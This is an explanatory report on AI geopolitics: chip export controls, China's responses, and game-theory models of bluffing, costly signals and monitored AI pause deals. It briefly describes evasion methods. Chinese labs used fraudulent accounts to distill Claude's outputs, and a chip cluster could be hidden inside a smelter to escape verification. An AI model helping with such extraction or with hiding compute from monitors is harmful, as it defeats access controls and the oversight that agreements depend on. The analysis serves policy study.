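# How states and AI developers anticipate rival responses to AI restrictions

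## What actors are trying to predict when they restrict AI

Governments and companies have begun to limit who may build advanced artificial intelligence, and how fast. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls (legal bans or licence requirements on sales to named countries or firms) to keep the best AI chips out of China. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies went further and asked for development itself to slow down. These are all restrictions, meaning measures that limit AI development or access to its inputs. Anyone who adopts a restriction is relying on a prediction about what others can and will do. If Chinese companies can make their own chips, or if Chinese leaders would sign a treaty and quietly ignore it, a measure that looked sensible may achieve little or backfire.

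Much of the argument concerns compute, the processing power from specialised chips that developers need to train and run AI models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million such chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. A developer short of chips can make up some of the difference by distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

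### Three kinds of restriction

A state can impose a restriction on a rival, such as the chip controls on China, without the rival's consent. The officials who draft it have to guess what Chinese firms will do without the chips and whether the Chinese government will retaliate.

A country can also restrict its own AI development, either by pausing the training of more capable models or by pacing, which means slowing the rate of improvement without stopping. For the United States, the question is whether Chinese developers would continue at the same speed if American developers paused or slowed down. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the common intuition is that they would, and that they would eventually take the lead.

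Rivals can also agree on restrictions together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on the risks of superhuman AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Assessing this proposal requires predicting whether China would sign and whether it would comply.

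People often confuse mutual restrictions with unilateral ones. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter proposes a mutual pause and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be madness. The supporter asks whether the worry is that China would refuse or that it would agree and then cheat, but gets no clear answer. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a partisan newsletter piece, makes a better argument than any the satire gives the opponent. It argues that nobody could verify a pacing deal with China, so in practice the deal would slow only the United States. If that is right, an agreed restriction would amount to a unilateral American one. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their plan for much the same reason, which is that the parties do not trust each other.

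Proposals can also combine different kinds of restriction. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace while urging tighter curbs on Chinese model makers. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily treated both as another attempt to hold China back. That reaction is poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown without the curbs.

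### What a rival might do

The possible responses fall into six groups.

- Acceptance means living with a restriction and keeping to it. The nearest AI example is a partial one. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, designed weaker models to stay within the US limits, and Chinese firms bought them. Harithas counts about 790,000 of two early versions, with Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance among the buyers.
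- Evasion means getting round it. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.
- Retaliation means imposing a cost in return. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely took this as an answer to wider American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).
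- Building a substitute removes the need for the restricted good. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. The foreign share falls from 34 percent to 21 percent in a year.
- Public compliance with secret breach has no AI example yet, because the United States and China have agreed no limit on AI development that either could break. Harithas describes how hiding might work: a large cluster of chips could sit inside an aluminium smelter, where its appetite for electricity would pass for ordinary industry.
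- Indifference means that the restriction no longer touches much that the rival cares about. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, neither government's early account of the talks mentioned export controls. Xi had raised them regularly with President Biden. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that China had grown more confident in its own chips.

The quiet of September lasted about two months. On November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its controls on selling chips to cover renting out their use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates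 that the threshold equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, so the earlier quiet probably meant that Chinese leaders had got used to the old controls, not that they didn't mind controls in general.

"China" also includes several actors who respond differently, so a forecaster who expects retaliation and one who expects China to build its own chips may both be right. While the ministry was issuing its threat, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for domestic chips, and shares in the AI developer MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5 percent. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) reports both moves.

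### Willingness and ability

To predict whether a rival would agree to a limit on AI, a state or developer needs to know what the rival's leaders fear and want. Predicting whether the rival could keep developing AI without foreign chips and models requires quite different evidence, about its factories, engineers and access to other people's work.

ChinaTalk's article is mainly about ability. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and on past trends that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. If so, Chinese developers owe a good part of their position to following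 American ones closely, and an American slowdown would leave them with less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would lose the United States some of its lead but probably not all of it. The article calls the evidence on distillation scarce and notes that the seven-month figure is based on public release dates, although American companies often hold their best models back for months.

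Rented and smuggled chips also matter. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggling. Harithas thinks national totals are misleading, because China needs only enough chips in one place to keep one laboratory at the frontier. He estimates that China could already match training runs of 100,000 chips, but expects improvised supply to fail once a single model needs millions.

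These numbers don't show what Chinese leaders would choose, and the fact that China is behind in AI is used to support opposite forecasts. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that Chinese companies, with less compute and slower progress, think runaway self-improving AI is still a long way off. They see no imminent crisis and want to close the gap, so Chan sees little reason for them to slow down. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue argues that China has more to gain from a pause because it is losing the race. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predict that China will reject any deal that fixes it permanently in second place. Much seems to depend on whether Chinese leaders expect to catch up, since a freeze would deprive them of that chance but would help them if they expect to fall further behind. China's ability to compete therefore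 affects its willingness to accept restrictions through its leaders' beliefs about that ability, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

### Who does the predicting

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the export rules. It drafted the November 2026 rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. These bodies do not always agree. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes an open rift, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complaining about Commerce's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. An official who has fought for a control has an obvious incentive to predict that it will work. Politicians also use forecasts to support their positions. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI, and also that AI companies can regulate themselves.

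Intelligence analysts are supposed to give their readers judgements free of politics. Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA, explained why this is hard in an essay republished in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016). The readers' jobs require them to advance a political agenda. Analysts also have years of their own expertise to defend, and Davis thought that the deepest experts were often the slowest to see a break with precedent.

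Companies make public forecasts with money at stake. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the chip controls a "failure" in May 2025, saying they had spurred Chinese firms to develop their own technology, according to Business Recorder's *China slams US ‘bullying’ over new warnings on Huawei chips*. Nvidia loses Chinese sales under the controls. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and has long backed the controls, disagrees. It says Chinese progress depends in large part on distillation, which takes advanced chips to do at scale. Both claims deserve consideration despite these interests, because Nvidia knows its customers and Anthropic can read its own server logs, giving each information that a disinterested academic would lack. For the same reason, the facts they report deserve more trust than the conclusions they draw from them.

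Chinese officials and firms must in turn guess what Washington will do next. Qi (2026) interviewed Chinese experts for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, and they said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, from the Russian-language outlet The Insider, summarises an article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, similarly complained that countries with a lead in AI use national security as a cover for cutting others off. Chinese planners may have acted on such forecasts. In January 2026 the United States reopened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) says that Chinese customs officers were then ordered to block it. This evidence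 is thin because Jordamøn is a pseudonymous newsletter writer, but it fits with the US commerce secretary's statement in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from those sales. Chinese chipmakers benefit from any belief that American supply cannot last.

### Bluffs, hopes and mistakes

A bluff is a threat, refusal or promise that misstates what the speaker would do, made to change what the other side does. Bluffing is easiest with cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they prove false. Game theorists give more weight to costly signals, because these are acts that a bluffer would lose too much by copying.

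A test case from November 2026 is still unresolved. On November 17 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with its new rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule took effect on November 19. Beijing's suspension of the minerals ban was about to expire, and it could have retaliated simply by letting that happen, but on November 24 it extended the suspension. The threat may have been a bluff, or Beijing may have only postponed its decision, since the extension lasts until late January, close to the end of the wider trade truce.

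Forecasters can also err through wishful inference, which means judging a rival's response more likely because they hope for it or because it supports a policy they already favour. They sincerely believe the forecast, whereas deliberate advocates know the evidence is weaker than they claim. An honest mistake comes from bad data or a poor model, so it should not consistently favour the outcome the forecaster hopes for.

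It takes more than one forecast to tell honest error from hope or advocacy. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, faced the same problem with transport projects. He reasoned that if poor data were to blame, the errors should average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. But rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7 percent on average, and 70 years of data showed no improvement. He blamed a mixture of self-deception and deliberate misrepresentation, with misrepresentation playing a larger part as political pressure rises. Researchers could run the same check on forecasts of rivals' responses by asking whether the errors tend to favour what the forecasters wanted, though there are far fewer AI restrictions than rail projects to study. Such a bias would not by itself separate hope from advocacy. For that, it would help to know what the forecasters told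 each other in private.

Mirror imaging is predicting a rival's behavior by assuming that it sees the situation and weighs the drawbacks as you do, whether or not you hope it does. Davis classed it among the biases that come from how people process information rather than from politics or ideology. Even analysts who have studied a foreign leader for years fill gaps in their knowledge with what would make sense to them. Chan sees mirror imaging among Western AI safety experts, who he says too often assume that China shares their worries. By his account, Chinese policymakers worry more about social unrest and chatbots that give the wrong answer on Taiwan.

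A related distortion is reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because the rival made it. China Daily's scorn for the September proposal might be an example, but its editors also had reason to object to the package's tighter curbs on Chinese firms. One defence against all these errors is to start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases.

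Wishful inference can bias a forecast in either direction. A hawk who wants no limits on American companies may want to believe that China would refuse a deal, while a supporter of a pause may want to believe it would accept. The Dossier compares a pacing deal to the Paris climate agreement, which it describes as having bound only the United States. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an August 2026 blog post by a supporter of a slowdown, describes a unique opportunity for a deal with China to cap new data centres. Each forecast suits its author's preferred policy, but that alone doesn't show that either is wishful, since a person may well favour a deal because they already thought China would accept it.

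### Main events, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and tightens the rules a year later, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* sets out.
- December 2024: China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- September to November 2025: Washington extends its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, China answers with controls on rare earths, and both governments shelve these measures for a year under a truce.
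- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial for H200 sales to China with case-by-case review.
- September 2026: American AI executives call for pacing, and Chinese officials and state media attack the idea shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.
- November 2026: Washington restricts the renting of advanced chips abroad; China threatens countermeasures, then extends its suspension of the minerals ban by two months.

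## Models of bluffing and credible signals

An American official who asks Beijing how it would respond to a new restriction will have trouble knowing whether to believe the answer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, raised the same problem about July 1914. He asked why German leaders did not ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, since believable answers might have kept Germany out of a ruinous war. Fearon's account of why such answers are hard to believe underlies much of the later work on bluffing between states, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI.

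### Why rivals misstate their intentions

Fearon, a political scientist, started from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain of winning, no deal is possible, because each values war at $80 and they can't both get $80 out of $100.

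Fearon argued that two rational governments could disagree that badly only if each knew things the other did not about its own weapons, plans or resolve (how willing it is to fight). But then both would gain by sharing what they know, because a shared estimate would reveal a settlement that both prefer to war. So ignorance alone doesn't explain why they fail to settle. Fearon's explanation is that governments don't tell each other the truth because they also want a good deal, and a state that exaggerates its resolve may get a better one.

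He used a simple model to show how this affects communication. State A takes some amount of disputed territory, and State B either accepts the loss or fights. A doesn't know how much B will tolerate, so taking more brings a bigger gain if B gives way but a higher risk of war. He then let B make an announcement before A acts, losing nothing by making it. If A took less after a fierce announcement than after a mild one, B would make the fierce one whether or not it meant to fight. A would learn nothing from it and would take as much as if B had kept quiet. In the case of chip controls, Beijing has as much reason to threaten retaliation against a new rule if it would do nothing as if it would follow through.

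States can also dismiss sincere threats as bluffs. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and he meant it. Berlin had already discounted the warning. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region. It could not use this to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. A country with a secret advance in chipmaking might similarly have to choose between advertising it to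 persuade Washington that export controls are futile and concealing it for fear of tighter ones. A forecaster who knows only that the country has an incentive to mislead can't tell whether its claims overstate or understate its strength.

### Paying to be believed

To show that it isn't bluffing, a state needs to do something that a bluffer would not. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in the 1950s that states could make their commitments credible by making it hard for themselves to back out. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) covers the later history of this idea. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that their own public will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money they can't get back, for instance by mobilising troops.

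In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, meaning that they never send a signal and then fail to act when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. A leader who has promised the public to fight can't easily back down if the other side also refuses to.

*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) weakens the result about bluffing. It points out that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens, and that mobilising also makes the state more likely to win a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing is possible again. An expensive act is therefore evidence against a bluff but doesn't rule one out.

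In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noted that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four types of signal. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked for AI examples of each type. The first three examples below are based on theirs. The fourth is an illustration closer to Quek's cases, which concern threats.

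| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only for breaking its word | A government publicly promises to test AI models and would lose face if it didn't |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A government builds large facilities for testing AI systems |
| Installment costs | Later | No | A country keeps running an accounting system for the chips in its data centres |
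| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | A country builds chip factories before threatening to refuse foreign chips |

Installment costs, which the sender keeps paying after its first action, are easy to overlook because people tend to notice only that action. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Fitting out existing European airbases to hold the weapons cost $384 million, while he estimates the upkeep of a single base at about $260 million a year. An observer who counts only the construction misses much of what the United States is paying. But the sender can sometimes stop paying, so installment costs may need to be backed by a separate promise.

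Reducible costs work as signals because the sender has already spent some of the money or effort that acting would take. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. His historical example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Just before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, he received a report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. Those preparations would have reduced the harm of a war to the United States without helping it to win. The report came with two others, that American forces had gone on high alert and that an invasion of Cuba was close, so nobody can say how much the hospital preparations influenced Khrushchev.

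*Signaling or Safeguarding*, a Purdue University dissertation, argues that sunk investments can work better than tied hands because they also prepare the sender for a conflict. That added benefit makes the chip factories in the table hard for observers to interpret. A country that expected Washington to cut it off would build the same factories even if it had no intention of refusing foreign chips, so the factories are weak evidence that the threat is real.

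The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a broader distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. A signal is something a state says or does to convey an intention, sincerely or not. *Robert Jervis*, a profile of him in a political science journal, describes indices as behaviour too costly, or too inherent to the actor, to fake easily. A ministry's statement about its AI plans is a signal, while the electricity that a country's data centres draw is closer to an index. An index is most trustworthy when the rival doesn't know that anyone is watching it, because a state that knows what others are measuring can manipulate the measurement. One suggestion, for example, is that China could hide a cluster of chips inside an aluminium smelter.

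### How much a threat should change a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, clearly shows the difference between a threat that is easy to make and an act that requires sacrifice. The numbers in this example are invented.

An analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will retaliate against a new export control. The rival then threatens to retaliate. The analyst believes that 90 percent of rivals who would retaliate would make this threat, and so would 70 percent of those who would not. In a group of 200 rivals, half of each kind, the threat would come from 90 who would retaliate and 70 who are bluffing. The threat therefore raises the analyst's estimate from 50 percent to 56 percent (90 out of 160).

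Suppose the rival instead does something expensive, which 60 percent of resolved rivals but only 10 percent of bluffers would do. Out of 100 resolved rivals and 100 bluffers, 60 and 10 would do it, so the chance that the rival is resolved is 60 out of 70, or 86 percent. The expensive act is much better evidence of resolve than the threat, even though fewer resolved rivals would take it, because the ratio of resolved rivals to bluffers is six to one for the act and nine to seven for the threat.

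The absence of a threat also changes the forecast. A rival that makes no threat is one of 10 resolved rivals or 30 bluffers, so the chance that it is resolved falls to 25 percent. Forecasts also depend on the starting estimate. An analyst who began at 20 percent would reach only 60 percent after the costly act, so two competent analysts can watch the same event and still disagree about what comes next.

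If every rival makes the threat, the ratio is one to one and the forecast stays at 50 percent, which is Fearon's result for announcements that a rival loses nothing by making. The assumption in the example that 30 percent of bluffers keep quiet therefore implies that something restrains them.

Nobody has 200 comparable rivals to count, so analysts have to guess these percentages, and wishful thinking can bias their guesses. An analyst who favours a control and wants China to accept it need only assume that bluffers make threats as often as rivals who would follow through. Under that assumption, a threat from China is no evidence that it would retaliate, even though the reasoning looks rigorous.

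### Reassuring a rival about an AI lead

Besides making credible threats, a country that asks a rival to accept a limit, or to do nothing while it pulls ahead, has to make a believable promise about what it will do with its lead. Fearon's other explanation for war, which he called a commitment problem, matters more here. Even two states that know everything about each other may fail to agree if one would gain by breaking the deal later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

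In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They define this as a lead so large that the United States could get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI would necessarily make this possible, but they worry that a rival might attack first out of fear that it would.

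Their model adapts Fearon's, with this order of moves:

1. Chance decides whether State A, the leader, is restrained or aggressive. State A knows which it is, while State B knows only the odds. State A then chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack before A's AI is ready. A war costs each side an amount *c*.
3. If B has held back, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive A gains *V* by doing so and B loses *L*, which is more than *c*. If A leaves B alone, neither gains or loses.

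Sunk costs fail completely as a signal of restraint here. An aggressive State A wants to avoid an early war even more than a restrained one does, because it also expects to gain *V* later. Only a sunk cost greater than *c* + *V* would deter it from sending the signal, but a restrained State A would accept at most *c* to avoid the war. This reverses the usual logic of threats, in which the sincere party is willing to bear more. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

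A tied-hands signal, in which A faces a penalty only if it uses its advantage against B, can work. If the penalty is at least *V*, even an aggressive A gains nothing by using its advantage, so B doesn't need to know whether A is aggressive, and it still doesn't. The signal would also reveal A's type only if an aggressive A preferred an early war to leaving its advantage unused and the penalty exceeded *V* by at least *c*.

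A penalty that large is hard to find, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. Sums that look enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and other governments could hardly punish a state that no longer needed them. American voters might not mind a president breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

They also describe a type-shift problem, which is that a restrained government may not stay restrained. Officials leave, and those who remain may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. If A turns aggressive before the last move with probability *p*, B will hold back only if *p* is at most *c*/*L*. If being dominated would be ten times as bad for B as a war, the limit is 10 percent, and a rival looking ahead two or three American elections might easily estimate a higher risk. The formula applies to signals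 that work by revealing A's character. A penalty of at least *V* would also restrain a government that had turned aggressive, unless that government had come to value domination more.

Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals, and they suggest putting AI chips in escrow, meaning a third party holds them as security. The United States could house a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would not need the chips back on a fixed date, which removes the temptation to keep its promise only until then. But no one knows how many chips would be enough, and a country capable of dominating its rivals might be able to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like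 this today.

The more modest proposals include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and requiring the U.S. president to consult Congress before a first strike. Some could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon published new rules for AI-designed weapons, a rival might conclude that such weapons were coming.

The problem is easier if the rival is uncertain. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose, for illustration, that B gives each a 50 percent chance. The combined risk is 12.5 percent, slightly over the 10 percent limit, so B attacks. Lowering the last figure to 30 percent cuts the risk to 7.5 percent, and B holds back. If B were certain of the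 first two, the United States would have to lower the last figure from 50 percent to 10. A rival that expects to catch up eventually is also easier to reassure, because the promise only has to last until then.

This result is fairly hopeful, but continued progress in AI could weaken it by making a decisive advantage look possible and near. Patell and Guest also give State B only two choices, war or waiting. A real rival could steal models, build its own chips or offer a treaty, and their model can't predict which the rival would choose.

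### When the receiver misjudges the cost

All these models make the strong assumption that the receiver can work out roughly how much a bluffer would lose by sending a signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, noted that there was little direct evidence that leaders understand costly signals as the models require, although both tied-hands and sunk-cost signals did affect the Israeli legislators they tested. The historical evidence is discouraging for tied hands in particular. Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, which found little sign that fear of punishment by voters played a crucial part in any of them.

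In the invented example, a costly act raised the forecast to 86 percent because the analyst believed that only 10 percent of bluffers would take it. If the analyst underestimates the sacrifice involved and believes that 40 percent of bluffers would take it, the forecast rises only to 60 percent. The increase is then about a quarter as large, although the rival has made the same sacrifice.

University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected partners access so that they could prepare their defences. If holding back its best model cost Anthropic a lot of money, the decision was good evidence that the company would restrain itself when it saw a danger. But TPI Media Group reported scepticism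 alongside the alarm, since awe at the company's technology is good for business and there were rumours of a stock market listing. On that view, withholding the model was a form of advertising that a company with no scruples might also have used. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without knowing what Anthropic expected to lose or gain.

Rivals may not even know who is sending a signal. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that their interests may conflict with those of their home country. Foreign observers don't always distinguish a company from its government. Patell and Guest quote a finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst in Beijing who thinks this way could mistake one company's voluntary slowdown for American policy, or dismiss it because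 another American company was speeding up.

The models have a more fundamental limit as forecasting tools. If wars happen because each side lacks information about the other, an outsider usually lacks it too. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke (1999) therefore concluded that explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. By the same reasoning, a forecaster might learn how often a certain kind of rival retaliates and still have little idea whether a particular rival will.

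### When words alone can be believed

Fearon's case against cheap talk allowed for an exception, which is that states that meet often enough in similar disputes may care about their reputations. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, built a theory on this. In her model, states face each other again and again, and one that others catch bluffing finds it harder to communicate, and to get what it wants, for some time afterwards. So a state has reason to save its threats for the issues that matter most to it. This would explain why some bluffers in the invented example keep quiet. It also means that a threat can be believable without any voters to punish the leader who made it, which is helpful for judging a one-party state. (Quek cites studies suggesting that authoritarian leaders face such punishment as well.)

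Bluffing can damage a reputation only if others recognise the bluff. An unclear outcome, like that of China's November 2026 threat over chips, would protect a bluffer's reputation.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) describes a case that reputation doesn't explain. In the autumn of 1876, Russia privately asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Germany had made no public promise, nobody had moved troops, and the wording was too vague for anyone to call it a bluff later. Russia still believed the reply. It expected Germany to support Austria from then on, and according to one Russian diplomat it dropped the idea of declaring war.

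Trager argues that a state faces consequences when its threat is believed. A country that learns of another's hostility may look for new allies, build up its forces or strike first. A state that cares little about the issue would rather not provoke these responses, so it doesn't make the threat. He compares this to asking a job applicant about flying experience. An applicant will exaggerate if the answer only affects the salary, but an inexperienced one has good reason to be honest if the job is flying the plane.

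Cheap talk can convey information only when the two sides share some interest, so it conveys nothing when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China share some interests over AI. If Washington believes a Chinese threat to cut off minerals, Americans have a reason to find other suppliers, which would reduce China's leverage. Beijing therefore has a reason not to make the threat lightly.

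A state's demands can also be informative. In *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, Trager argues that a state that asks for more risks losing a compromise that the other side would have granted without a fight. If Beijing refused any limit on AI training unless Washington also lifted its chip controls, it would risk losing a smaller deal that it might have had. China would be less likely to take that risk if it badly wanted the smaller deal. In *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager (2010) shows that costless statements can also change beliefs more when talks cover two issues at once than when they cover one, which is relevant to governments that bargain over chips and minerals together.

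Much of this talk happens in private. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-16* (2019), a set of reviews of Trager's later book on diplomacy, describes the book's emphasis on costless exchanges such as private discussions. Forecasters outside government rely mostly on public statements, which leaders also write for their own citizens. These forecasters may never see the private statements that were meant to inform.

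Silence can also be misleading. In the invented example, a rival that made no threat was probably not going to retaliate. But in Trager's model, a determined state may say nothing because a warning would give its opponent time to prepare. War can then break out even though the opponent would have given way if it had known the state would fight. Similarly, if China planned to answer the next chip control by cutting off a critical mineral, it might stay silent to keep Washington from stockpiling. Until China acted, Washington would see the same silence as if China had decided to accept the control.

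## Models of when a rival would accept a limit

When forecasters can't rely on what a rival says, they can ask whether accepting a limit would serve the rival's interests. Several models published in 2026 are attempts to answer this question for AI. How accurate the answer must be depends heavily on the offer.

### How sure the side making the offer has to be

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gains 10 if a rival accepts its offer and loses 4 if the rival refuses. The loss might arise because the country slowed its own laboratories first to show good faith. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, making the offer produces a gain on average when 10*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 4/14 (about 29 percent).

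If the offer instead lapses on refusal, nobody slows down until both sides have signed. The loss from a refusal is then only 1, perhaps in lost time and some embarrassment at home, and the threshold falls to 1/11, or 9 percent. Two analysts who put the chance of acceptance at 15 and 45 percent would give opposite advice about slowing first, but both would consider the lapsing offer worth making. An error caused by hope or hostility therefore does less harm with the lapsing offer.

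This rule ignores cheating. A lapsing offer protects a country if its rival refuses, but not if the rival breaks the deal without the country noticing. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the rival signs and secretly breaks the deal, causing a loss of 8, the chance of real acceptance has to exceed about 15 percent instead of 9.

### An agreement with a time limit

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* how much time a country would have to notice a breach and respond, and whether that is enough for both sides to be willing to sign. Gan has in mind proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

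The players are two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They consider a 36-month pause, and the game runs as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret.
3. If one cheats, the monitors may find out in time. The other country can then restart its own programme, which puts both back in the race.

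Before the cost of monitoring, the payoffs are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan calculates each country's payoffs from assumed values. Each country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4, and expects half of that control if both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 90 percent of 3 (survival plus half of control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

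A country is deterred from cheating if it expects to do no better by cheating than by complying. Cheating has a payoff of 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if somebody does. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it, because the average payoff falls to 2.5, which is no more than the payoff from complying. A country that cheated anyway would still get away with it 68 percent of the time.

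Each country will join a pause only if monitoring costs it no more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing rather than racing. That cost depends on the response window, the time between the start of a secret advance and the moment when it is too late to answer. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to keep the chance of discovery at 32 percent. With Gan's numbers, the cost to each country is 10.34 divided by the window in months. For a 12-month window the cost is 0.86, which both countries would accept. The cost reaches 1.5 at a critical window of 6.89 months, and if the window is any shorter, at least one country would rather race.

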